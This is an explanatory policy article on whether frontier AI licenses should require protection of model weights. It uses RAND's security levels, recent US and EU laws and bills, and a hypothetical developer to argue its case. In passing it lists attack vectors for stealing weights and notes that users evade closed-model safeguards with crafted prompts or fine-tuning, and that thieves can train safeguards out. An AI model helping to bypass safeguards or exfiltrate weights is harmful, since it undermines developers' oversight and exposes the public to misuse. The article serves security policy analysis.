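# Information security and model weight protection as a condition of a frontier AI license

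## What a security condition on an AI license would require

A company would need a frontier AI license from a government agency before it could train or release the most capable AI models. Under a security condition, the agency could refuse or revoke the license if the company's computers, buildings or staff procedures fell short of a stated standard for protecting what it builds. The United States has no such license, though the idea has had backers in Congress since 2023, when Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing for advanced models. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, sketched possible security terms: development in secure facilities on secure hardware, controls on who can reach the model, a program against insider threats (people with authorized access who steal, leak or sabotage), and hardware-level protection for the model's weights.

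### Why stolen weights matter

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves. They start out random, and the model can do nothing useful. Training adjusts them, using an enormous body of data, until the model can write software or pass a bar exam. The developer stores the final weights in a file, which is terabytes in size for the largest models, and usually has other copies, called checkpoints, saved during training. Anyone with one of these files and suitable computers can run the model, or train it further on new data to make an altered version, called a fine-tune.

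Nearly all the expense lies in producing the file of weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organization RAND (2024), cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to run a model over a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Those models are old now, but theft is worthwhile because training a model costs so much more than running it. A thief needs computing power to run the model and some knowledge of its architecture, the structure the weights fit into, and may be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief does not have to supply the training data, algorithmic improvements or months of computing that went into producing the file.

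Most people who misuse a model never have access to its weights. They send requests through a website or their own software to the developer's servers, which run the model and return only the answer. The developer can log, screen and refuse requests, and close the account. These defenses are imperfect. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that users get around the safeguards of closed models with cleverly worded prompts, or by fine-tuning the model through the developer's own service. Still, because every request goes through the developer's servers, a developer that notices abuse can respond to it.

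Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model on machines that the developer cannot see. The developer then cannot screen requests or close the thief's account, and the thief can train the safeguards out of the model. NTIA described these consequences for weights that developers publish, but they apply to stolen weights too, because they follow from having the file. NTIA suggests that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, where legal action could help stop their spread. That would hamper a criminal gang more than a foreign government with its own data centers.

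Theft of weights can also go unnoticed, because an intruder can copy the file and leave the original intact, as the trade publication SecurityWeek pointed out in 2024. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press accounts of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

These security requirements do not apply to open-weight models, whose developers have put the weights online for download. RAND observes that securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public. A security condition would therefore either exempt open-weight developers or, in effect, forbid them to publish their weights.

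### License, condition and duty

People use "licensing" loosely for almost any strict rule, and the differences between those rules matter. For example, a rule might require that nobody be able to copy a full set of weights without a second person's approval. At Tarn Labs, an invented developer, three hundred employees can download a checkpoint from a research cluster, and nobody reviews the logs.

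Suppose first that Tarn needs a license that depends only on tests for dangerous capabilities, with no security condition. Tarn passes the tests, so it keeps its license, and the agency has no authority to act on the loose checkpoint.

If security is a condition for obtaining the license and inspectors find that Tarn's cluster allows unsupervised copying, the agency refuses the application, and Tarn may not go ahead until it fixes the problem. How much this achieves depends on which activity the license covers. Smith describes several designs: a single license that a developer must obtain before development starts and then maintain; separate licenses for the data center, for training and for deployment; or a license for deployment alone, for which the agency reviews how the developer trained the model. If the license covers training, the refusal comes before there is anything to steal. If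 it covers only deployment, the checkpoint may have been exposed for months before the agency looks at it. A refusal at that stage cannot retrieve a copy already taken, although the threat of refusal gives Tarn a reason to improve its security earlier.

Suppose security is a condition for keeping the license. Tarn had good controls when it got its license, but later loosened access to the cluster to speed up a project. The agency can suspend or withdraw the license, and Tarn must then stop the licensed activity, but the weights still exist. An order that only stopped Tarn from selling access to the model would leave the weights on the same cluster, where the same three hundred people could access them, so a sensible suspension would also have to cover how the weights are stored.

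Under a general legal duty, a statute requires every large developer to protect its weights, or to publish a security plan and follow it. A developer such as Tarn needs no permission to train and sell its model, and can lawfully continue until the government acts against it. If an auditor, a whistleblower or a theft reveals a security lapse, the government can seek a fine or a corrective order. The duty can be enforced before any theft occurs if audits are frequent enough. A licensing requirement differs because the developer cannot begin the licensed activity until the government approves it.

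Real proposals do not separate these categories cleanly. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study that draws on seven existing US security regimes, outlines a system of mandatory standards. Developers of high-risk models would register, submit a security plan, and go through review, approval and inspection. Penalties would include suspension of operations. For Tarn, this would be much like a license. The study also describes an authorization for companies that want to sell to the federal government. If the government revoked it, Tarn would lose its federal customers but could keep serving everyone else.

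### RAND's scale of attackers and defenses

Any of these rules needs a way to measure security, and the obvious candidate is the one in RAND's 2024 report. Its researchers interviewed 32 people, including national security officials, staff of frontier AI companies and specialists in insider threats, and looked for real-world instances of each method of attack. They identified 38 attack vectors in nine categories, counting as a vector any distinct technique that brings an attacker closer to the weights. Many are mundane, such as tricking an employee into revealing a password or finding a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. Attackers can also bribe or blackmail staff, get their own candidate hired, tamper with equipment the company buys, or pick up signals that leak from its hardware. Some will have zero-days, which are software flaws that the vendor does not yet know about.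 The list extends to armed break-ins and military takeover.

RAND warns that investing in defenses against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another, because each can offer an independent route to the weights. This is a reason not to base a license on any scoring system that lets excellent encryption offset lax supervision of staff.

The researchers then divided attackers into five categories of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the definitions and adapts the scale to unpublished knowledge of how to build models. Each category has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. To decide where a control belonged, the researchers asked experts to rate how feasible each attack was for each category of attacker,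 from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They put a control against a given attack in the lowest level whose matching attacker scored above 1. They then adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, since controls interact and a system needs backups in case one fails.

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Resources behind one operation | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs; basic security training |
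| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; logs of all sensitive interactions; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far less money but real access | Insider-threat program; software interfaces that hinder copying; approval by more than one person for sensitive actions |
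| SL4 | Leading state agencies in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; confidential computing, which shields weights while in use; vetting of investors |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Complete network isolation of stored weights; supervised access for everyone; protection equivalent to that for Top Secret material |

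The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 also has every control from SL1 to SL3. SL3 requires two independent layers of security, SL4 requires four, and SL5 requires eight. The levels address insider threats only from SL3 up. RAND explicitly says that SL2 excludes them, even though insiders are among the biggest risks to a company at that level. A license that required an insider-threat program would therefore include part of SL3.

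RAND's security levels offer only modest assurance. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the attacker its level is meant to stop, while one at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most top-priority operations. The feasibility scores cover a single operation against an average technology company with no more than SL1 security, and RAND notes that the odds of at least one success rise with the number of attempts. If each attempt had a hypothetical 2 percent chance of breaching a developer, fifty independent attempts would have a 64 percent chance of causing at least one breach. By RAND's definitions, the top cyber powers can each mount more than a hundred SL4-class operations a year, though not all against the same company.

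The experts largely agreed on what belongs in SL1 and SL2, and differed over details at SL3. They disagreed about nearly everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 controls were enough against any attacker, while others doubted that any system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. An agency that wrote SL2 into a license would have the support of most of these experts, but if it required SL4 it would be taking a side in their disagreement.

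RAND wrote its report for security teams inside AI companies and the policymakers who deal with them, and described its scale of security levels as "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime". *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, calls the benchmarks preliminary. The report also leaves open which models need which level, and RAND acknowledges a lively debate over whether some need securing at all. An agency that adopted the scale would have to settle both questions and define phrases like "increased guarding" precisely enough for an inspector to check. That work has begun for the highest level with *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first revision of a standard for AI data centers that builds on RAND's term.

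### US law and the four positions

According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Congress had passed no federal AI law by mid-October 2026, and federal policy rested mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders. California, New York and Illinois have frontier safety laws, which the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of 23 July 2026, would replace with federal rules, as Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The bill would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to outside review. It would license the organizations that assess developers, rather than the developers themselves. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a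 company's development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and only through a federal judge. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note of 5 November by the law firm Baker Botts, describes that draft as one of several competing proposals. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft is in force.

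There are four positions on this gap. Advocates of making security a condition of the license argue that some models could cause such severe harm that the government should check a developer's defenses before that harm is possible. Smith contrasts this with liability, which applies only after harm has occurred.

Other proposals would require developers to publish frameworks and undergo audits, without having to apply for permission. The Great American AI Act, the June 2026 draft from which the FRONTIER Act came, called for developers to publish frameworks covering security procedures and for independent organizations to audit them under the Commerce Department's oversight, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026).

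A third camp would rely on the executive branch's national-security powers, which the government has already used. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that export-control restrictions led Anthropic to halt access to two of its models on 12 June 2026, and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, the day after the restrictions ended. On 2 June, the White House had issued Executive Order 14409, which asked developers for early access to their models. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* dates the order two days before the House draft.

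Some companies object to a legal requirement to guard model weights. In comments to NTIA, the software company Databricks argued that the benefits of open models substantially outweigh their marginal risks, and that developers should be free to release weights "even at the frontier level". GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, told the agency that the evidence of marginal risk did not justify government restrictions.

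These camps disagree partly about values, but much of their disagreement is about practical matters. Mitch and colleagues look to nuclear, chemical and health care regulation for lessons, but it is unclear how well rules for nuclear plants and defense contractors suit a product that customers use over the internet all day. A rule that covers only weights might miss the algorithmic secrets that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want to protect. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, so requiring SL5 for a license then would have effectively banned whatever the license covered. RAND's experts disagreed about whether to cut access to weights to a few dozen people. Policymakers would also have to choose between government inspectors and private auditors, and decide how soon a company must report a theft that it may only suspect. An agency that checks a developer's defenses will also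 hold a detailed description of them, which could itself be a target for theft.

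## The case for making security a condition of a license

Tarn Labs, our hypothetical developer, has good commercial reasons to guard its weights. A thief could sell the model to a competitor, or run it and undercut Tarn's prices. Supporters of a security-conditioned license accept this but argue that Tarn will still spend too little on security if left to decide for itself, and that the public may find out only when the damage can't be repaired.

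### Who pays for a theft

Suppose a developer faces a 5 percent chance each year that its model weights will be stolen. A theft would cost the developer $2 billion in lost business and everyone else $50 billion, because criminals would use the model to attack hospitals and banks. Better controls would cut the yearly chance to 3 percent, saving the developer an average of $40 million a year and everyone else $1 billion. If the controls cost $200 million a year, the developer will not buy them, even though they would save society as a whole $1.04 billion a year. These figures are made up, but the same problem arises whenever controls cost more than they save the developer and less than they save society.

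Economists call the $50 billion an externality, a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision. *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary by Anderljung, Schuett and Trager of a 2023 paper they wrote with many others, explains why this cost could be large. A theft can put a frontier model in the hands of many groups that could never have trained one, which they call the Proliferation Problem. They expect thieves to try harder as models become more useful and more expensive to train.

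A court could in principle close the gap by making Tarn pay the whole $50 billion, but an October 2026 opinion piece, Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, gives a reason to doubt that this would work. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The law allows that limit because insurance, bonds and compensation funds can pay the victims of a chemical plant explosion, but no fund could pay for a catastrophe that killed a large part of humanity. The piece concludes that licensing, testing before deployment and a power to halt have to come first. This reasoning is much weaker for ordinary crime, such as a gang using a stolen model for fraud, because the victims can be repaid and the threat of lawsuits might make Tarn careful enough. The argument supports licensing models whose theft could cause mass deaths, but gives little support to licensing every commercial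 model.

Suppose that Tarn's managers want to pay for the controls anyway. Moving the weights to a more isolated cluster would delay their next model by two months, and a rival could release first. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described developers as caught in a race in which even the worried ones are afraid to slow down, according to Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI*. Long-term contracts add to the pressure. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, about 80 percent of which it cannot cancel. A license would require the same security work of every American developer, so none would fall behind the others by doing it.

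Competition does not prevent all voluntary delay by leading developers. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in an essay that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported. But he does not think that voluntary restraint is enough. In the same essay he asked for legislation, including thresholds that companies must meet before advancing their models further and a government power to block models that fail safety tests.

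An American license would not bind developers in China, which is a serious objection to most rules that slow American companies down. The objection is weaker against a security requirement, because a foreign government that can copy the weights gets the benefit of the American lead without doing the work. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could require the companies to fix this before they train more powerful models. Wiblin presents no evidence of a theft, but his suggestion does not depend on one having happened. The companies would have to be able to meet the requirement, however, since a rule that none could satisfy would stop American training without affecting Chinese training.

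Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that people often learn what a model can do only after training it, or even after deploying it, which he calls untenable when malicious actors could steal the model. This is the argument for checking security before training as well as before release, since a license that covered only deployment would leave the weights exposed during the months when nobody yet knew how dangerous they were.

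### What the proposals would require

"Frontier AI Regulation," a 2023 paper by Anderljung and others, lists a licensing regime for deployment, and potentially for development, as one of several ways to enforce safety standards. It says that high cybersecurity standards would "likely" be appropriate to protect against theft, but it does not make them a condition of the license. It also leaves open whether licensing was warranted or feasible at the time. Some of the co-authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft, and the summary warns that this could bias the paper toward the companies' interests.

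The next year, Senator Mitt Romney and four colleagues introduced the Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, which lapsed when that Congress ended two weeks later. The bill covered general-purpose and some specialized models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Before deploying such a model, a developer would have had to run a government-designed evaluation and send the results to a new office in the Commerce Department. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days and prohibited deployment. Anyone who knowingly deployed a prohibited model would have faced up to ten years in prison.

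The act's security clauses are only loosely connected to this review. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, working with the National Security Agency and others, would have written or chosen standards to safeguard "model weights and other sensitive information", and developers would have had to follow them. Suppose that Tarn's model passes the evaluation, but three hundred employees can still copy its weights. The reviewers must "ensure" that Tarn complies with every requirement of the act, including the security standards. Yet the office can prohibit deployment only if it finds that the model poses insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. An official could argue that badly guarded weights leave such a risk unmitigated, because a thief could remove the model's safeguards. But Tarn's lawyers would have a decent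 case that the review measures mitigation by the model's outputs.

Tarn would certainly face a fine of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. That would be enough to make it buy the $200 million controls in the earlier example, if the office noticed the problem and fined Tarn close to the maximum. The bill therefore combines a power to veto deployment with a mandatory security standard, which is not clearly the same as a license that depends on security. It also covers only models "accessible to users in the United States", so a developer could argue that a model still in training was exempt, even though a thief could copy it just as easily.

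A true license appears in ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a plan from an advocacy group that wants to prohibit superintelligent AI. An independent commission would issue three kinds of license:

- A training license, for any developer whose model will take more than 10^25 operations to train. Applicants would submit plans for managing risk, including procedures for shutting the system down.
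- A compute license, for cloud providers and data centers that can perform more than 10^17 operations per second. Holders would track their hardware and verify who their customers are.
- An application license, for developers who build products on a licensed model. They would declare what the product is for, and the commission would automatically approve products that closely resemble ones it had already licensed.

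ControlAI's plan would license developers by activity, so a model that could help build a biological weapon and a harmless one of the same size would need the same training license. A separate power to set standards would cover cybersecurity, physical security and insider threats. ControlAI writes that only companies meeting "safety requirements" could proceed, which suggests that a company with a poor insider-threat program would not get a license, but the plan does not state this explicitly. It also does not make a data center's compute license depend on protecting the weights it stores. Congress would need to add both conditions if it wanted the plan to prevent theft.

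Belfield would build up to a license in stages. Companies would start by notifying the government of large training runs, and would later have to submit a structured argument that each run is acceptably safe, with details of its information security. Eventually a regulator could refuse to approve the run. In parallel, companies would begin by describing their protections against theft, which would become "more codified and stricter" as models grew more dangerous. Belfield offers RAND's scale as an example of how to codify them, and expects that companies would need help from their country's intelligence agencies at SL4 and SL5. Writing in September 2024, he believed that no company met SL3. For enforcement, he proposes that the government could stop a company that refuses oversight from accumulating the advanced chips that a frontier training run needs. His scheme starts as a duty to report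 and becomes a security-conditioned license once the regulator can refuse a training run because its security is inadequate.

The most recent of these plans, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), has no named author. It calls for a common scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, similar to the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. Federal scientific, defense, intelligence and health agencies would together write the levels, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over the AI, and publish them within six months. Federal examiners based inside the most advanced developers would check whether the safeguards match each model's risk and protect it from theft. This plan is the closest of the five to a graded security rule, since more dangerous models would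 need stronger protection. It is not a license, though, because a developer would not need permission to start training or to release a model. The examiners would "identify and address" risks, but the framework does not specify what they could do if a company refused to cooperate.

Congress has shown more interest in testing models than in making security a condition of a license. Senators Hawley and Blumenthal, who had called for licensing in 2023, introduced a bill in 2025 that would make developers submit their largest models to an Energy Department testing program before deployment. Developers would have to hand over the weights on request, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell's framework of 7 October 2026 calls for independent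 audits before release. On 4 December 2026, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* listed the leading proposals for the next Congress as safety standards, independent evaluation, incident reporting, transparency rules and shutdown switches. Licensing was not among them, and the article reported no clear consensus among lawmakers on which proposals would make it into a final bill.

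### How graded requirements might work

None of these proposals includes a finished table showing how much security a model needs at each level of capability. AI companies have already adopted the general idea of tying security to capability. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares policies from twelve companies and finds that they set capability thresholds and commit to protecting model weights. Under a license, the agency would set the thresholds, which the companies now choose for themselves and can change.

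The table below illustrates what the agency might write into Tarn's license, using RAND's levels. Each row pairs a harm with the attackers most likely to want a model that could cause it.

| What tests of the model find | Security required | What Tarn must do if the model reaches this row during training |
|---|---|---|
| It adds little to what people can already do with public tools | SL2 | This is the starting point: continue training and repeat the tests on a fixed schedule |
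| It gives criminals substantial help with cyberattacks | SL3 | Tell the agency, pause training, and move every checkpoint behind SL3 controls; resume when an inspector confirms them |
| It gives a trained team substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon, or breaks into well-defended networks with little guidance | SL4 | Tell the agency, pause training, and take every checkpoint offline; resume only with a new approval |
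| It could give a government a major military advantage, or do most of the work of designing a more capable successor | SL5 | Tell the agency, pause training, and take every checkpoint offline; the license stays suspended until Tarn meets SL5, or Tarn deletes the model |

Suppose that Tarn starts training with SL2 security. Three months later, a scheduled test shows that the model can find and exploit flaws in widely used software, which puts it in the second row. Tarn pauses training and starts work on SL3. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) sets out 262 controls, adapted from a federal catalog of security measures, against 31 types of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND designed the controls so that a company could put them in place in six to twelve months. Tarn's computers could therefore stand idle for longer than the training run was meant to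 last, and its managers would know this when they decided how hard to look for dangerous abilities.

The pause also cannot undo a theft that has already happened. The model acquired its new ability before the day of the test. Tarn may have saved several checkpoints since then, all under SL2 controls, and a professional criminal group could have copied one of them the week before the test.

A better rule would keep Tarn's security one row ahead of its latest test results. Tarn would need SL3 before it started training and SL4 before it continued past the second row. If a test then gave a surprising result, the model would still be adequately protected while Tarn upgraded for the next step. But Tarn would have to pay for SL3 even if the model turned out to be harmless. A two-row jump between tests would still leave the weights exposed, so the tests would have to be frequent enough to make such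 a jump unlikely.

Interrupting a developer's work in this way now has some precedent. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before employees can use it, and again before release. OpenAI also reports that it has paused internal training when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company set these rules itself, and they address the model's behavior more than the risk of theft. Still, they are evidence that a frontier developer can stop partway through and resume later.

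### When the tests are wrong

Every row of the table depends on correctly measuring what the model can do. If the tests rate a model too low, the license will require too little security, and Tarn will be in full compliance when a thief takes the weights. Suppose developers train twenty models that belong in the SL4 row, and the tests rate one in ten too low. On average, the license will leave two of them at SL3, which is not meant to stop leading state agencies.

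Errors of this kind are likely. Anderljung and colleagues observe that the abilities of new models are hard to predict, and that researchers have repeatedly drawn out further abilities by training a model more, giving it software tools or wording requests differently. A thief with the weights can do all of this, with no time limit. The tests therefore have to measure what a model could do after a determined attacker had worked on it, which is harder than measuring how it responds to questions from Tarn's staff. A federal plan from OpenAI also relies on severe-risk evaluations, and the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, warned in June that these depend on methods "that do not yet exist".

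Proponents have several replies. One is to put the burden of proof on the developer, as the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, recommends for decisions about release. A model with an unclear test result would then go in the higher row of the table until Tarn showed that it belonged in the lower one. Tarn would also lose its incentive to run weak tests, since they could not prove that the model was safe.

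Belfield would use computing power as the first trigger, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, and the figure doesn't depend on a test that could be wrong. However, compute is a crude guide to danger, and the choice of threshold matters a lot. Belfield estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is above ControlAI's threshold and well below the one in Romney's bill. Better training methods can also produce the same abilities with less compute, and Belfield accepts that major progress of this kind would weaken his scheme. Compute works better as a way to set a minimum requirement. Every model above the threshold would need, say, SL3 whatever the tests find, and test results could only raise the requirement.

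The proponents' best reply may be that companies already use the same tests to decide how carefully to guard their weights, and that an auditor or a court would have to use them too. A license does not make the tests any worse, but it does give their results larger consequences, since a mistaken high rating could halt a company's main project for a year.

Supporters of this condition disagree somewhat about how cautious to be. Belfield wants oversight to be proportionate to risk, so that the government does not needlessly slow low-risk training runs. A strict burden of proof is more cautious. If no test can rule out a dangerous ability, every new frontier model goes into the SL4 or SL5 row. The tiers then no longer distinguish between models, and the license requires every frontier developer to be able to keep out foreign intelligence services.

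## The case for security duties and audits without a license

Many people who want better weight security would require Tarn Labs to protect its weights, publish how it does so, let outsiders check, and pay if it falls short, but would not make it get a license first. California, New York and Illinois have enacted versions of this approach, and the European Union has a stricter one. Under most of the American versions, a company with poor security can comply by describing it truthfully.

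### Why not require a license now

An agency that grants licenses needs a standard to inspect against. RAND's experts could not agree on one for the highest security levels, so an agency that licensed the most dangerous models would have to guess. Every developer would then build to that guess, even if it was wrong. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out California's law, call this an evidence dilemma, because acting too early can entrench bad policies and waiting can leave society exposed. They would let companies, which have much of the expertise, design their own protections and disclose the evidence, while the government checks their claims. The idea comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which state legislators cited when writing the law.

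The standards are immature enough to justify leaving SL4 out of the law for now, but not SL2, which most of the experts accepted. Evidence about theft is also hard to collect, since thefts can go unnoticed. A year of published security plans would show how companies guard their weights, but not whether those protections would stop a foreign intelligence service.

A licensing agency could also become a bottleneck. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 models trained with more than 10^26 operations by 2027 and over 200 by 2030, or nearly 60 new models a year. If each security review took a team 90 days, the longest that Senator Romney's bill allowed, a team could finish four a year, and the agency would need about 15 teams. With only five, its backlog would grow by more than 30 models a year. However, weight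 security depends mostly on buildings, networks and staff, which change more slowly than models. The queue would be much shorter if the agency licensed Tarn's data center once and inspected it periodically.

Auditors can be scarce too, but under a duty the shortage does not stop developers from working. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill that would license assessors instead of developers, would require the biggest companies to hire a licensed assessor. The requirement would not start until a year after the Commerce Department had licensed one with room for a new client. Until then, the companies could keep training models without an assessor checking that their security was good enough.

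Supporters also argue that legislators can start with light rules and tighten them as they learn. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency and building an evidence base for later regulation. The record so far partly supports this argument. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the lighter SB 53 a year later. SB 1047 had originally included third-party audits, and SB 53's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, predicted in February 2026 that they could return, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July 2026.

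Lawmakers can also loosen rules. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislative leaders to amend it with lower penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). Congress could go further by overriding state laws. The House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Anthropic's draft bill would also override some of these laws.

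### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act imposes the most direct duty. Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and for its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10^25 operations to train a model, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU regime covers more models, risks and harms than any current US state law. A developer can sell a model without the European Commission's approval, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by demanding information, ordering changes and imposing fines.

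The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including at least insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. The code's security measures include a register of every device and location that stores unreleased weights, alerts when someone copies them to an unmanaged device, background checks for people with access, and outside security reviews. Signatories can substitute other measures that achieve the same end.

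California's SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches ten subjects, including "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer", according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The version of Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state Senate uses the same words. New York's law requires plans that cover cybersecurity against model theft, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

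| Rule and status | Developers covered | Requirement on weights | Outside check | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | Those with models that pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations | Provide adequate protection | Commission can request information and evaluate models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a description of security practices | None | $1 million per violation |
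| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Publish and follow a plan that covers model theft | None | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| Illinois act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Same as California | Yearly compliance audit from January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Over 10^26 operations; in the past 36 months, over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Yearly compliance audit; for the biggest developers, also a review of adequacy at least every six months | $1 million per violation per day |
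| Anthropic's draft, a private proposal | Very large models, and yearly AI revenue over $500 million or AI research spending over $1 billion | Publish a safety plan | Regular reviews by registered evaluators | A court-ordered halt in narrow cases |

Illinois is the first state to require these audits, as Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes. In the Senate version of the bill, the duty to publish a framework also starts in 2028. Mondaq reports that OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law and, on the day the state House passed it, released a governance framework designed to fit all three states' rules. OpenAI's speed could mean that the states' rules are workable, or that they require little beyond what leading companies already do.

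The revenue thresholds leave a gap. Suppose a laboratory has raised $3 billion, spent most of it training a frontier model, and sells nothing. Its weights would be as dangerous if stolen as those of a company with millions of customers. Yet the three state laws would not require it to describe how it protects those weights, and the FRONTIER Act would exempt it for lack of revenue. Anthropic's draft would cover it if it spent more than $1 billion a year on research, because a developer needs to meet only the revenue threshold or the spending threshold.

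The FRONTIER Act also includes a filing requirement that resembles a license, but the Commerce Department would not assess a company's security before accepting the filing. A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without filing a yearly statement and paying a fee. The statement covers only the company's name, offices, owners and contacts. The penalty for operating without a statement is $10,000 a day.

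### If a developer truthfully describes weak security

Suppose Tarn earns $6 billion a year and has spent more than $10 billion on AI over the past three years, enough to put it in the strictest tier of every rule in the table. It publishes this accurate account of its security: "Three hundred employees can copy checkpoints from our research cluster, and any of them can do so alone. We keep logs but read them only after an incident."

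Tarn has probably complied in California, because it has described its practices and follows them. The attorney general could argue that the document is not a framework, because SB 53 defines a framework as protocols to "manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". That argument might work against a company with no protections, but Tarn keeps logs and limits access to employees, and the law sets no minimum level of protection.

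Suppose a rival promises that two people will approve every copy of its weights, and an engineer once skips the second approval. The rival has broken its own framework and could owe up to $1 million, although its security is far better than Tarn's. A cautious lawyer would advise both companies to promise less. SB 53 also lets a company weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

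Publicity is supposed to counter this by letting customers, investors and reporters compare what companies promise. It works poorly for weight security, because SB 53 lets developers redact what they must to protect their cybersecurity. Tarn would have a good reason to redact its paragraph about the research cluster, because a thief could learn from it where to look. Tarn would have to describe the character of the redaction, as far as it safely could, and keep the full text for five years. The public would still not learn how weak the controls were.

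New York's law would probably lead to the same result. It requires developers' plans to describe their practices "in detail". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also includes a section on rulemaking authority, so regulators might demand a fuller account, but that would not reduce the number of employees who can copy the weights.

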